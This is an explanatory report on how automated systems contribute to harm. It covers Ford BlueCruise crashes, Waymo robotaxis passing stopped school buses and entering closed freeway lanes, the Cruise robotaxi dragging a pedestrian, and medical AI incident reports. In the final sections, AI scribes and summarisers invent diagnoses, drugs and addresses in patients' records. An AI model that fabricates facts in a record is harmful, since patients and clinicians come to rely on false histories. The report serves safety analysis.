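Ford says the driver is responsible. The company has repeatedly described BlueCruise as a driver-assistance system that does not avoid crashes. CarComplaints.com reports in *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* that Ford said its systems "do not replace the driver's attention, judgment, and need to control the vehicle". Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford also told regulators its safeguards had worked as designed and most incidents came from inattention or misuse.

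In both crashes, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. Ford told drivers in its manual to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and the San Antonio driver had received two warnings within half a minute.

But the NTSB objects to the design of the safeguards, which worked as Ford intended. In San Antonio, the distraction timer reset after very short glances, as it was built to do. In Philadelphia, Ford's design let a driver go 27 mph over the limit through a work zone in hands-free mode. The NTSB argues that instructions and warnings have limited effect on people who are monitoring automation, so carmakers should expect inattention and design their systems for it. In the agency's announcement, *NTSB Finds Automation Overreliance Contributed to Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* (2026), its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, put the responsibility on manufacturers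 and federal regulators.

The agency is more careful in its formal conclusions about cause. For the Philadelphia crash, it lists Ford's failure to tie the speed-limit function to BlueCruise as a contributing factor. For the San Antonio crash, it lists the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, but not the driver monitoring. It criticises the timer in a separate finding, but does not claim that a better one would have prevented the crash.

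Ford had evidence before launch that drivers might misunderstand hands-free driving systems. Confidential documents from 2018 and 2019 show that some participants in its research stopped paying attention or failed to respond when the car signaled them to take over, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. In one trial, which used General Motors' rival system for comparison, 80% of participants missed important signals that the system had switched off, Jacobs reports. A quarter assumed the car could keep steering if the lane markings disappeared.

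Ford says that it then improved the displays and the wording of its warnings, and that neither its research nor customer feedback has shown any confusion since the launch. That may be true, but the NTSB found that unfamiliarity played no part in the San Antonio crash or in any of the partial-automation crashes it had investigated before. The driver in San Antonio understood that he had to watch the road, and he still looked at the screen most of the time. Clearer instructions help people who misunderstand the system much more than people who have come to trust it through months of uneventful driving.

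Ford also told the Wall Street Journal that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving "if drivers pay attention", and that customers have travelled more than half a billion miles with it. The first claim leaves out the main difficulty, which is how many drivers pay attention and for how long. The mileage is more useful, but it means little without a reliable count of crashes and a comparison with similar cars on the same roads. NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise after the 2024 crashes and has received more than 2,000 reports of problems from drivers. Ford says that about three dozen of these involved crashes, nine of them in hands-free mode. The low number is somewhat reassuring, though Ford did not learn of either fatal crash from its own cars' data.

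Holding drivers responsible is compatible with changing the design. A court may reasonably blame a driver who ignored the road, but regulators setting requirements for future cars have to assume that some drivers will ignore it too.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB made six new recommendations:

| Addressed to | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation. They should cover which other safety systems must be on at the same time, how design can keep drivers involved and discourage misuse, and the maximum speeds that the systems can safely handle |
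| NHTSA | Require new cars with partial automation to notify their maker automatically of crashes that it must report |
| NHTSA | Require these cars to record whether the automation was available and in use, what warnings the driver received, and any faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up repeated short glances, can tell the road from a phone held in front of it, and warns often enough to keep glances away short |
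| Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new vehicles |
| Ford | In new vehicles, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can set the speed above the legal limit |

It also repeated an earlier call for all new cars to detect drunk drivers and prevent or limit their driving. Congress had required a federal rule on this by November 2024, but NHTSA missed the deadline.

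Requiring emergency braking to be on would not have helped either driver, because both already had it on. A tighter speed setting could have helped considerably in Philadelphia but little in San Antonio, where the car was only about 5 mph over the limit. Better monitoring might have helped in both crashes. No recommendation directly calls for Ford to drop the 65 mph rule, although guidelines on maximum speeds could discourage carmakers from offering hands-free driving at speeds where the cruise control ignores stopped vehicles. The two recommendations addressed to Ford apply only to new vehicles, not to cars already on the road.

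US regulators may also be slow to act. The NTSB first asked for standard crash data from automated cars in 2017. NHTSA later planned to consider requiring it, but dropped the plan in 2025. When the NTSB issued a new version of its request, it classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable the same day. The European Union has moved faster, requiring all new passenger cars since July 2024 to record the state of their safety systems before a crash. Since July 2026, they must also track the driver's gaze and warn of distraction.

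## Investigations and recalls of driverless cars

A driverless car has no driver whose inattention could contribute to an accident, but people elsewhere still affect its behavior. Engineers decide which of its rules takes priority when two conflict, and remote staff respond to its requests for guidance.

Investigators can also learn about incidents other than crashes, because the company owns the cars and collects their recordings, and many school buses carry cameras that film passing traffic. Much of the evidence therefore concerns traffic violations in which nobody got hurt.

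### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

When a US school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers generally have to stop too, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away past its left side, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It passed close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing news coverage. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

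By November 20, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), written by the district's lawyers, describes a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to self-driving safety researcher Philip Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

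Waymo's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains why some of the company's cars did not stay stopped for school buses. Waymo programs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new version, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of the way.

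These cars had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly, but two sensible rules conflicted and the software gave priority to the wrong one. The Atlanta incident may have had a different cause. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports that Waymo said that car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. If so, some of the missing context never reached the software, although a human driver might have guessed from the stopped bus and the children that the lights were flashing.

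Waymo's engineers identified the priority problem in October and installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. The recall Waymo filed on December 10, which covered 3,067 vehicles, formally recorded this fix. Waymo reported 12 police citations related to the problem and no collisions. It said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

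The district had already concluded that the fix was not working, because five of the 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on November 5 that updates were in place. That evidence is weak, since Waymo was still installing the software until November 17 and some of those cars may not have had it. Violations after November 17 are harder to explain.

### A wrong answer from a remote agent

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, in clear weather and daylight, an empty Waymo car passed a school bus that had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. The bus was in the right-hand westbound lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out, and the car was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this preliminary account.

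The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In total, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and none crashed.

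In the San Antonio crash, the car failed to respond to a hazard and the driver wasn't watching. In Austin, the car stopped for the bus, and its software flagged uncertainty and requested remote help. The person who responded supplied false information, and the software acted on it. Waymo says its software can reject remote advice, but it did not do so here, even though the car had initially stopped.

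The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No", and its account does not mention complacency. An agent who usually gets easy questions might look less carefully. But the picture could also have been unclear, or the agent could have misunderstood what counted as an active signal. Telling agents to concentrate would not fix either of those problems.

Waymo could make such an error less dangerous, without knowing its cause, by programming the software to require stronger evidence to move than to stay stopped. Waiting until the bus left would have briefly delayed an empty car, but driving on could have killed a child. Asking a second agent might help less, because two people looking at the same unclear picture would often make the same mistake.

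The other drivers may have influenced the car as well. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that their passing the bus prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. When several cars go past a bus, a driver might reasonably wonder whether its signals are off. The five drivers also show why Waymo compares its cars with people. Judging that comparison requires knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass a stopped bus per encounter, which one incident cannot show.

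### Violations after the recall

The Austin district had counted 24 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo vehicles by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The count had risen by five in about eight weeks, while the earlier rate would have added about 12. Schools were closed for part of that time, so the fix may have helped less than these figures suggest. Another Waymo passed an Austin bus on March 25, and the NTSB began investigating that case too, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

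Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, responded in January that the company's cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If that is right, violations were rare per encounter. But all the cars run much the same software, so a fault that rarely appears in any one car can recur across the fleet until engineers fix it.

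On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents, and has not concluded that the recall failed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This can be true even if most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, because the later incidents may have clustered in the winter and early spring, before further improvements took effect. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's total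 is not public. Austin alone had reported 16 violations by November 18, so if NHTSA counted all of those, it must have found at least about 16 more after the fix. The rate could still have fallen, because the period after the fix was much longer.

Seven months without a citation is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and police don't issue a citation for every violation. The first incident that Waymo traced to the August software, on September 22, 2025, did not lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. Monthly counts of violations and of the stopped buses the cars met would show much more clearly whether the problem has gone away.

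### A pedestrian the software lost track of

In Austin, the remote agent had time to prevent the error but gave the wrong answer. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her while pulling over. Remote staff saw what had happened, but the robotaxi had already started moving again. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned.

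The Cruise car and a Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the woman started across the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, and oncoming traffic then forced her to stop in front of the Nissan.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 to 5.3 seconds before | The woman crosses the Cruise car's lane while it accelerates from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, having predicted that she will be clear in time |
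| 4.8 seconds before | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan could meet, but it does not consider a collision between them |
| 2.9 seconds before | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| 2.0 seconds before | The software stops tracking her, and afterwards identifies her only intermittently |
| 0.78 seconds before | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0.25 seconds before | The software orders braking and steering |
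| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds after | It stops, with her underneath |
| 1.83 seconds after | It starts pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |
| Within 5 seconds after | Remote staff connect and find the car already moving |
| 8.8 seconds after | It comes to its final stop |

Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash, concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted it, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. But Koopman concludes from the same analysis that braking as soon as the woman entered the lane would have avoided hitting her, and that a cautious driver might have slowed on seeing someone stranded in traffic a few feet away. The Nissan's driver did much worse, hitting her without braking and then fleeing.

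The dragging is easier to judge. It happened as the car pulled over to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the danger of another crash. Pulling over might have made sense after a side impact, but a person was trapped under the car, and one of its cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. It found no hardware or software failure, so the danger came from what Cruise had designed the system to do.

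The car waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving again, so nobody in the remote centre could have intervened. Once connected, the staff could see and hear enough to know that a person had gone onto the hood. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi*, argues that after a crash with a pedestrian, the car should have waited for remote confirmation before moving. That rule would not have prevented the first impact but would have given the staff a chance to stop the dragging.

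Michigan Public (2023) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless operations later that month, saying the company had withheld footage of the dragging. Driverless cars may provide far better recordings of a crash than ordinary cars do, but investigators often depend on the company to hand them over.

Waymo's software made a related mistake in May 2026. One of its cars correctly stopped at the signal of a police officer directing traffic at an intersection. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. When the road ahead cleared, the car moved off without permission and collided with another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. Waymo found that its software did not reliably keep following an officer's command while the officer was out of sight. It completed an update on November 6 and filed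 a recall on November 19.

Like the Uber software that discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions, both systems had an important fact but did not use it. Better sensors might help a car keep a person in view, but engineers also have to make the software retain what it has already detected.

### The child struck in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

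Waymo presents the collision as evidence of its cars' safety. In a statement that Blad quotes, the company said the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a stopped vehicle, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's peer-reviewed model estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

The estimate supports the claim that the software reacted quickly. But it takes as given the car's speed when the girl appeared, and the dispute is partly about whether the car should have been going slower. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car used "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

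If the Waymo had been going 15 mph instead of 17, the same braking from the same point would probably have stopped it before it reached her. Stopping distance under hard braking rises with the square of speed, so the distance in which a car slows from 17 to 6 mph is enough to stop it from almost 16 mph. By the same reasoning, even a human with the slower reactions in Waymo's model would probably have stopped from 10 mph. Waymo may be right that its software reacted better than a person would have, but a more cautious driver, whether human or software, would have avoided the collision.

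It is less clear how much caution the scene called for. According to NHTSA's opening document, the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, which had video, says she got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed in front of that car. Children may step out of a line of cars outside a school in the morning, so a local parent might slow down. But many drivers would probably have continued at 17 mph, well below the limit. NHTSA and the NTSB are still investigating.

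The car handled the aftermath much better than the Cruise car did. It stopped almost immediately, and a remote agent called 911 and later directed it to the curb.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways in November 2025. Baron reported at the time, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, that Waymo's managers knew roadworks and police activity could be different on freeways. Both caused trouble within a year.

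In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger said that his car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

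Waymo decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributed the incidents to two problems, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone. It also sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, much as the school-bus software had given too much priority to keeping out of the way.

A Waymo software update was meant to improve recognition, change the priorities and make the car slow down when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered a construction zone. It began to resume freeway rides on June 25.

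Waymo's problem with closed lanes came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recorded eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo tightened its restrictions that day, but three more cars entered closed lanes on November 9. None of these incidents caused a collision or injury.

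On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. The DMV said the latest incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its changes work. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. On November 19 it filed a second recall over closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of the month it was still working on a permanent fix.

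Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said that driverless cars can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The freeway incidents give this view some support, since roadworks are common, Waymo had expected them to be difficult, and one round of repairs was not enough. But Waymo more specifically blames errors in recognition and priority, which engineers can work on. If the school-bus violations really have stopped, that fault took several attempts to fix but did not require software that understands a street as a person does.

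Waymo withdrew from freeways while it worked on the fault there, but in Austin it kept running during school hours while its cars were still illegally passing school buses. Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide when to stop operating if it knows its software keeps breaking a traffic law, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the Austin cars. A freeway crash is likely to be more severe, which may justify the difference. But the violations in Austin put children at risk, and pausing for a few hours a day would have removed that risk while Waymo tested the fix.

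Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The specialists can catch errors that the software does not report, but only if they pay attention, and inattention contributed to Uber's crash in Tempe.

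## Patient-safety reports and lawsuits involving medical AI

When a Waymo car illegally passes a school bus, cameras on the car and often on the bus record it. There may be no such recording when medical AI contributes to an injury, and the harm becomes known only if someone suspects the software and reports it. Many doctors and patients would never suspect it, because sick people often get worse for other reasons.

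US device makers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals and importers have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can file reports voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

Recalls and lawsuits can also reveal harm. In a recall, a maker corrects or withdraws a product, and a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents. Hospitals review serious incidents, often in private, and coroners examine some unexpected deaths. These investigators may learn much more about one patient than a MAUDE report contains, but only if they think to ask about the software.

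### What a report contains

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists the main contents of a MAUDE report: the device and its maker, the date, the type of event (malfunction, injury, death or other), a short description of what happened, and any comments from the manufacturer. No independent investigator has to examine the device or interview the doctor.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. Researchers therefore often cannot tell whether a report came from a specialist in a hospital or a patient at home.

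The classifications can also mislead. Only two of the 943 reports recorded a death. Both concerned users of a home blood-glucose monitor, and the relative who contacted the company did not blame the device in either case. Another report recorded an injury to a patient whose heart scan analysis was wrongly negative. The manufacturer found that an analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

A report about one patient cannot reveal some errors. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates an 80% chance of disease in someone who turns out to be healthy. This may not be a malfunction, since one in five patients given that estimate should be healthy. If the program gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is overestimating the risk, but nobody treating just one of them could tell.

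*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* explains that many events never reach the database because people do not connect the harm with a device, do not know how to report it, or work in a place where reporting is unusual. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors who find a program useless may ignore it and have no reason to file a report.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

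The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021, when the system had been on sale for about three years, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

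Before the change, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of TruDi malfunctions and one of an injury, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Since then it has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most of these cases the system allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after a major artery was damaged.

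Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, a surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen the opening of one of Erin Ralph's sinuses. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" him, that a carotid artery was injured, and that a clot formed. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of a similar operation in May 2023. She alleges that Acclarent rushed the AI to market and accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it.

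Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Both suits were still pending when Reuters published its investigation in February 2026.

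The same surgeon performed both operations. He had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014, and at least $135,000 of his fees related to TruDi. He may have used the system more than most surgeons, which would make it less surprising that both cases were his. But the two strokes could share a cause other than the software, so they are weaker evidence against the device than two strokes among the patients of unconnected surgeons would be.

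If the allegations are true, the system had a context gap, since it showed an instrument in the wrong place. It would still be unclear whether the surgeon relied on the system too much, because that depends on what else he could see and whether that should have made him doubt the screen. A court protective order covers the records that might answer this, and Reuters could not review them. Lawsuits can uncover much better evidence than a MAUDE report provides, but the public may not get to see it.

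The increase in reports is large, from eight in about three years to at least 100 in roughly four. But it doesn't show that operations became more dangerous, because the number of operations is missing. Suppose surgeons used TruDi 3,000 times before the change, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Operations after AI was added | Reports per 1,000 operations before | Reports per 1,000 operations after |
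|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| 37,500 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The same 100 reports could therefore mean that the risk rose twelvefold or that it fell by more than half. People may also have become more willing to report problems, especially after patients sued, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident.

Even a higher rate per operation would not show that the AI was responsible. Acclarent described the AI as identifying anatomy and planning paths, while most of the injury reports concern the position of instruments. A navigation system without AI can also show an instrument in the wrong place, for example if tissue has shifted since the scan. Investigators would need to know which features were on in each operation, and how often surgeons had similar accidents with those features off. Still, an increase this large is a good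 reason for the FDA to ask for that information.

### Bad data, wrong results and misuse

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of 1,357 devices that use AI. At least 115 of the reports, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern a broken part or a flat battery in a device that contains AI, so the total is a poor measure of how often AI fails.

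Even the reports that mention AI can be hard to interpret. At least 16 claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal event. It attributed some of the other reports to the way data was displayed, but declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case. Another report said that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, had mislabelled parts of the fetus. The report mentioned no harm to a patient, and the program's owner said it did not indicate a safety issue.

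Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports in Babic and colleagues' data: a system that identifies bacteria and other microbes, and the home blood-glucose monitor. This may only mean that their makers report diligently. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had just two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

Babic and colleagues cite earlier research on reports from 2015 to 2021, which found that errors by users were particularly likely to cause harm. That research covered 266 reports:

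| Problem | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The device collected no data | 203 | 76% |
| The device collected faulty data | 15 | 6% |
| The algorithm gave a wrong result | 25 | 9% |
| Other faults in the software or display | 5 | 2% |
| People used the device wrongly or for the wrong purpose | 18 | 7% |

The first two rows together make up 82%, but most of those reports described mechanical faults, such as a scanner that stopped partway through, and the great majority came from one model of mammography machine. The 82% is therefore weak evidence that bad input data is the main danger of medical AI. Only the 15 reports of faulty data resemble a context gap in which software works from misleading information.

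Patients were harmed in 10 of the 18 cases of misuse (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). These figures probably exaggerate how much more dangerous misuse is, because manufacturers have to report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, while people who misuse a device without consequences may never notice their mistake.

In five of the misuse reports, people checked a home heart monitor while having a heart attack. The monitor displayed "normal sinus rhythm", which can be correct during a heart attack because the monitor detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect a blocked artery. One user wrote that the result had led to a delay in seeking help. Because the users explained what they had believed, these reports show both a context gap and overreliance, meaning here the use of a system outside its design. The manufacturer attributed the events to user error, since the labelling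 stated that the monitor could not detect heart attacks.

### What recalls show

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require a maker to test them prospectively on patients. The FDA therefore depends heavily on problems being found after clearance. The agency also has fewer specialists to assess new devices. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025.

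Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. They found that 60 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, an average of three times each, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 79 (43.4%) came within 12 months of the device's clearance. The researchers estimated that 96.6% of all the devices got through their first year without a recall.

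Lee and colleagues report that the share of recalls that came early was about double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. This may be partly because AI devices are newer. The researchers collected their data in November 2024, so a device cleared in early 2024 could not yet have had a late recall. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

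Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 recall events. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, medical specialty and year of clearance. This supports testing devices on patients before sale, although makers who skip such tests may differ in other ways.

A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), looked for a link between recalls and the way people use devices. Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices studied, including 12 of the 31 with a reported usage problem (39%) and 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment, devices with a reported usage problem had about 3.3 times the risk of recall, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no real difference.

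Some of the problem descriptions also came from notices that makers issue when they correct a product, so some link with recalls is to be expected. "Usage" covers any failure to use a device as its maker intended, so it could include both a nurse who enters the wrong setting and a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without checking.

### False histories in patients' records

Some AI tools write the medical record. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the notes, and other programs summarise letters from hospitals. An error in the record can cause harm long afterwards, because the next doctor may take it as fact.

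A healthy man in his twenties in London received a letter inviting him to an eye screening for people with diabetes, which he did not have. In *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, Nolan (2025) traced the letter to a summary generated by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary left that out and described chest pain, breathlessness and probable heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

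Staff at the man's general practice had to review every summary before filing it. According to an NHS representative, the employee who reviewed this one spotted the mistake and began correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. The false diagnosis went into the man's record and apparently led to the screening invitation. The day after he opened the letter, he had a routine blood test, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. He said he wasn't diabetic, and they looked through his notes together and found the AI summaries.

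The representative called this a "one-off case of human error". Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both may be right about this case, but the second point matters more for preventing similar errors. A busy employee who has to correct many drafts will sometimes save the wrong file, and this would happen less often if the program invented fewer diagnoses. The invented address made this summary unusually easy to recognise as false, but a plausible diagnosis for an older patient might have stayed in the record.

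In another English case, a test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. An AI scribe dropped the word "null", and the patient was told they had the condition, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes what may be the same case. A patient who works in healthcare noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and got it corrected, but was told it was a typo.

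Tests suggest the tools often make such errors. Crooks and Liars' *Doctors Are Using AI Notes That Sometimes Make Sh\*t Up* (2026) describes a review by Ontario's auditor general of trials of 20 approved scribes on two simulated consultations. All 20 made an error or left something out in at least one consultation. Nine invented information about the patient, and 17 missed key details about mental health. No doctor corrected the drafts, so the trials cannot show how many such errors end up in real records.

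Doctors' own notes contain mistakes too, and Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer. One patient told the organisation that a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Scribes also save time. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) cites a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used them most saved more than half an hour of work a day. Doctors could spend some of that time checking the notes, though nothing requires them to.

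Patients are well placed to notice a false medical history, but they may not know that software wrote it. In a poll for Healthwatch, nearly 90% of the 2,795 people with an appointment in the past year were not aware of an AI scribe being used. Many of their appointments probably involved no scribe. But a patient who finds an error and doesn't know about the scribe will naturally blame the doctor, and won't mention AI in any complaint.

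### Why overreliance seldom appears in the record

Investigators of the San Antonio crash could work out where the driver had been looking in the five seconds before the crash. No agency routinely does anything similar for medical AI. Investigators would need to establish what the software displayed, what other evidence the doctor had, and whether the doctor examined that evidence before acting.

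In the London case, the employee found the error in the summary but mistakenly saved the uncorrected draft. The record would have looked the same if the employee had skimmed the summary, which would suggest complacency, or had read and believed it, which would suggest automation bias. The actual explanation became public only because a journalist asked for it. A warning before anyone files an uncorrected draft might have prevented this mistake, but it would do little for an employee who believed the diagnosis.

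MAUDE has the same limitation. Babic and colleagues found that many reports coded as algorithm malfunctions actually described errors by technicians or analysts, which the database does not track separately. The company that makes the software also usually writes the report, and it has a financial interest in whether it blames the software or the user.

Abridge, a company that makes AI scribes, already has some of the missing evidence. It told KFF Health News that it monitors the edits clinicians make to its notes, according to the article on HealthDay. Researchers could compare those edits with recordings of the consultations to see how many errors clinicians correct and how many they leave in. They would need the recordings because an unedited note doesn't show that a clinician missed an error; the draft may have been right.

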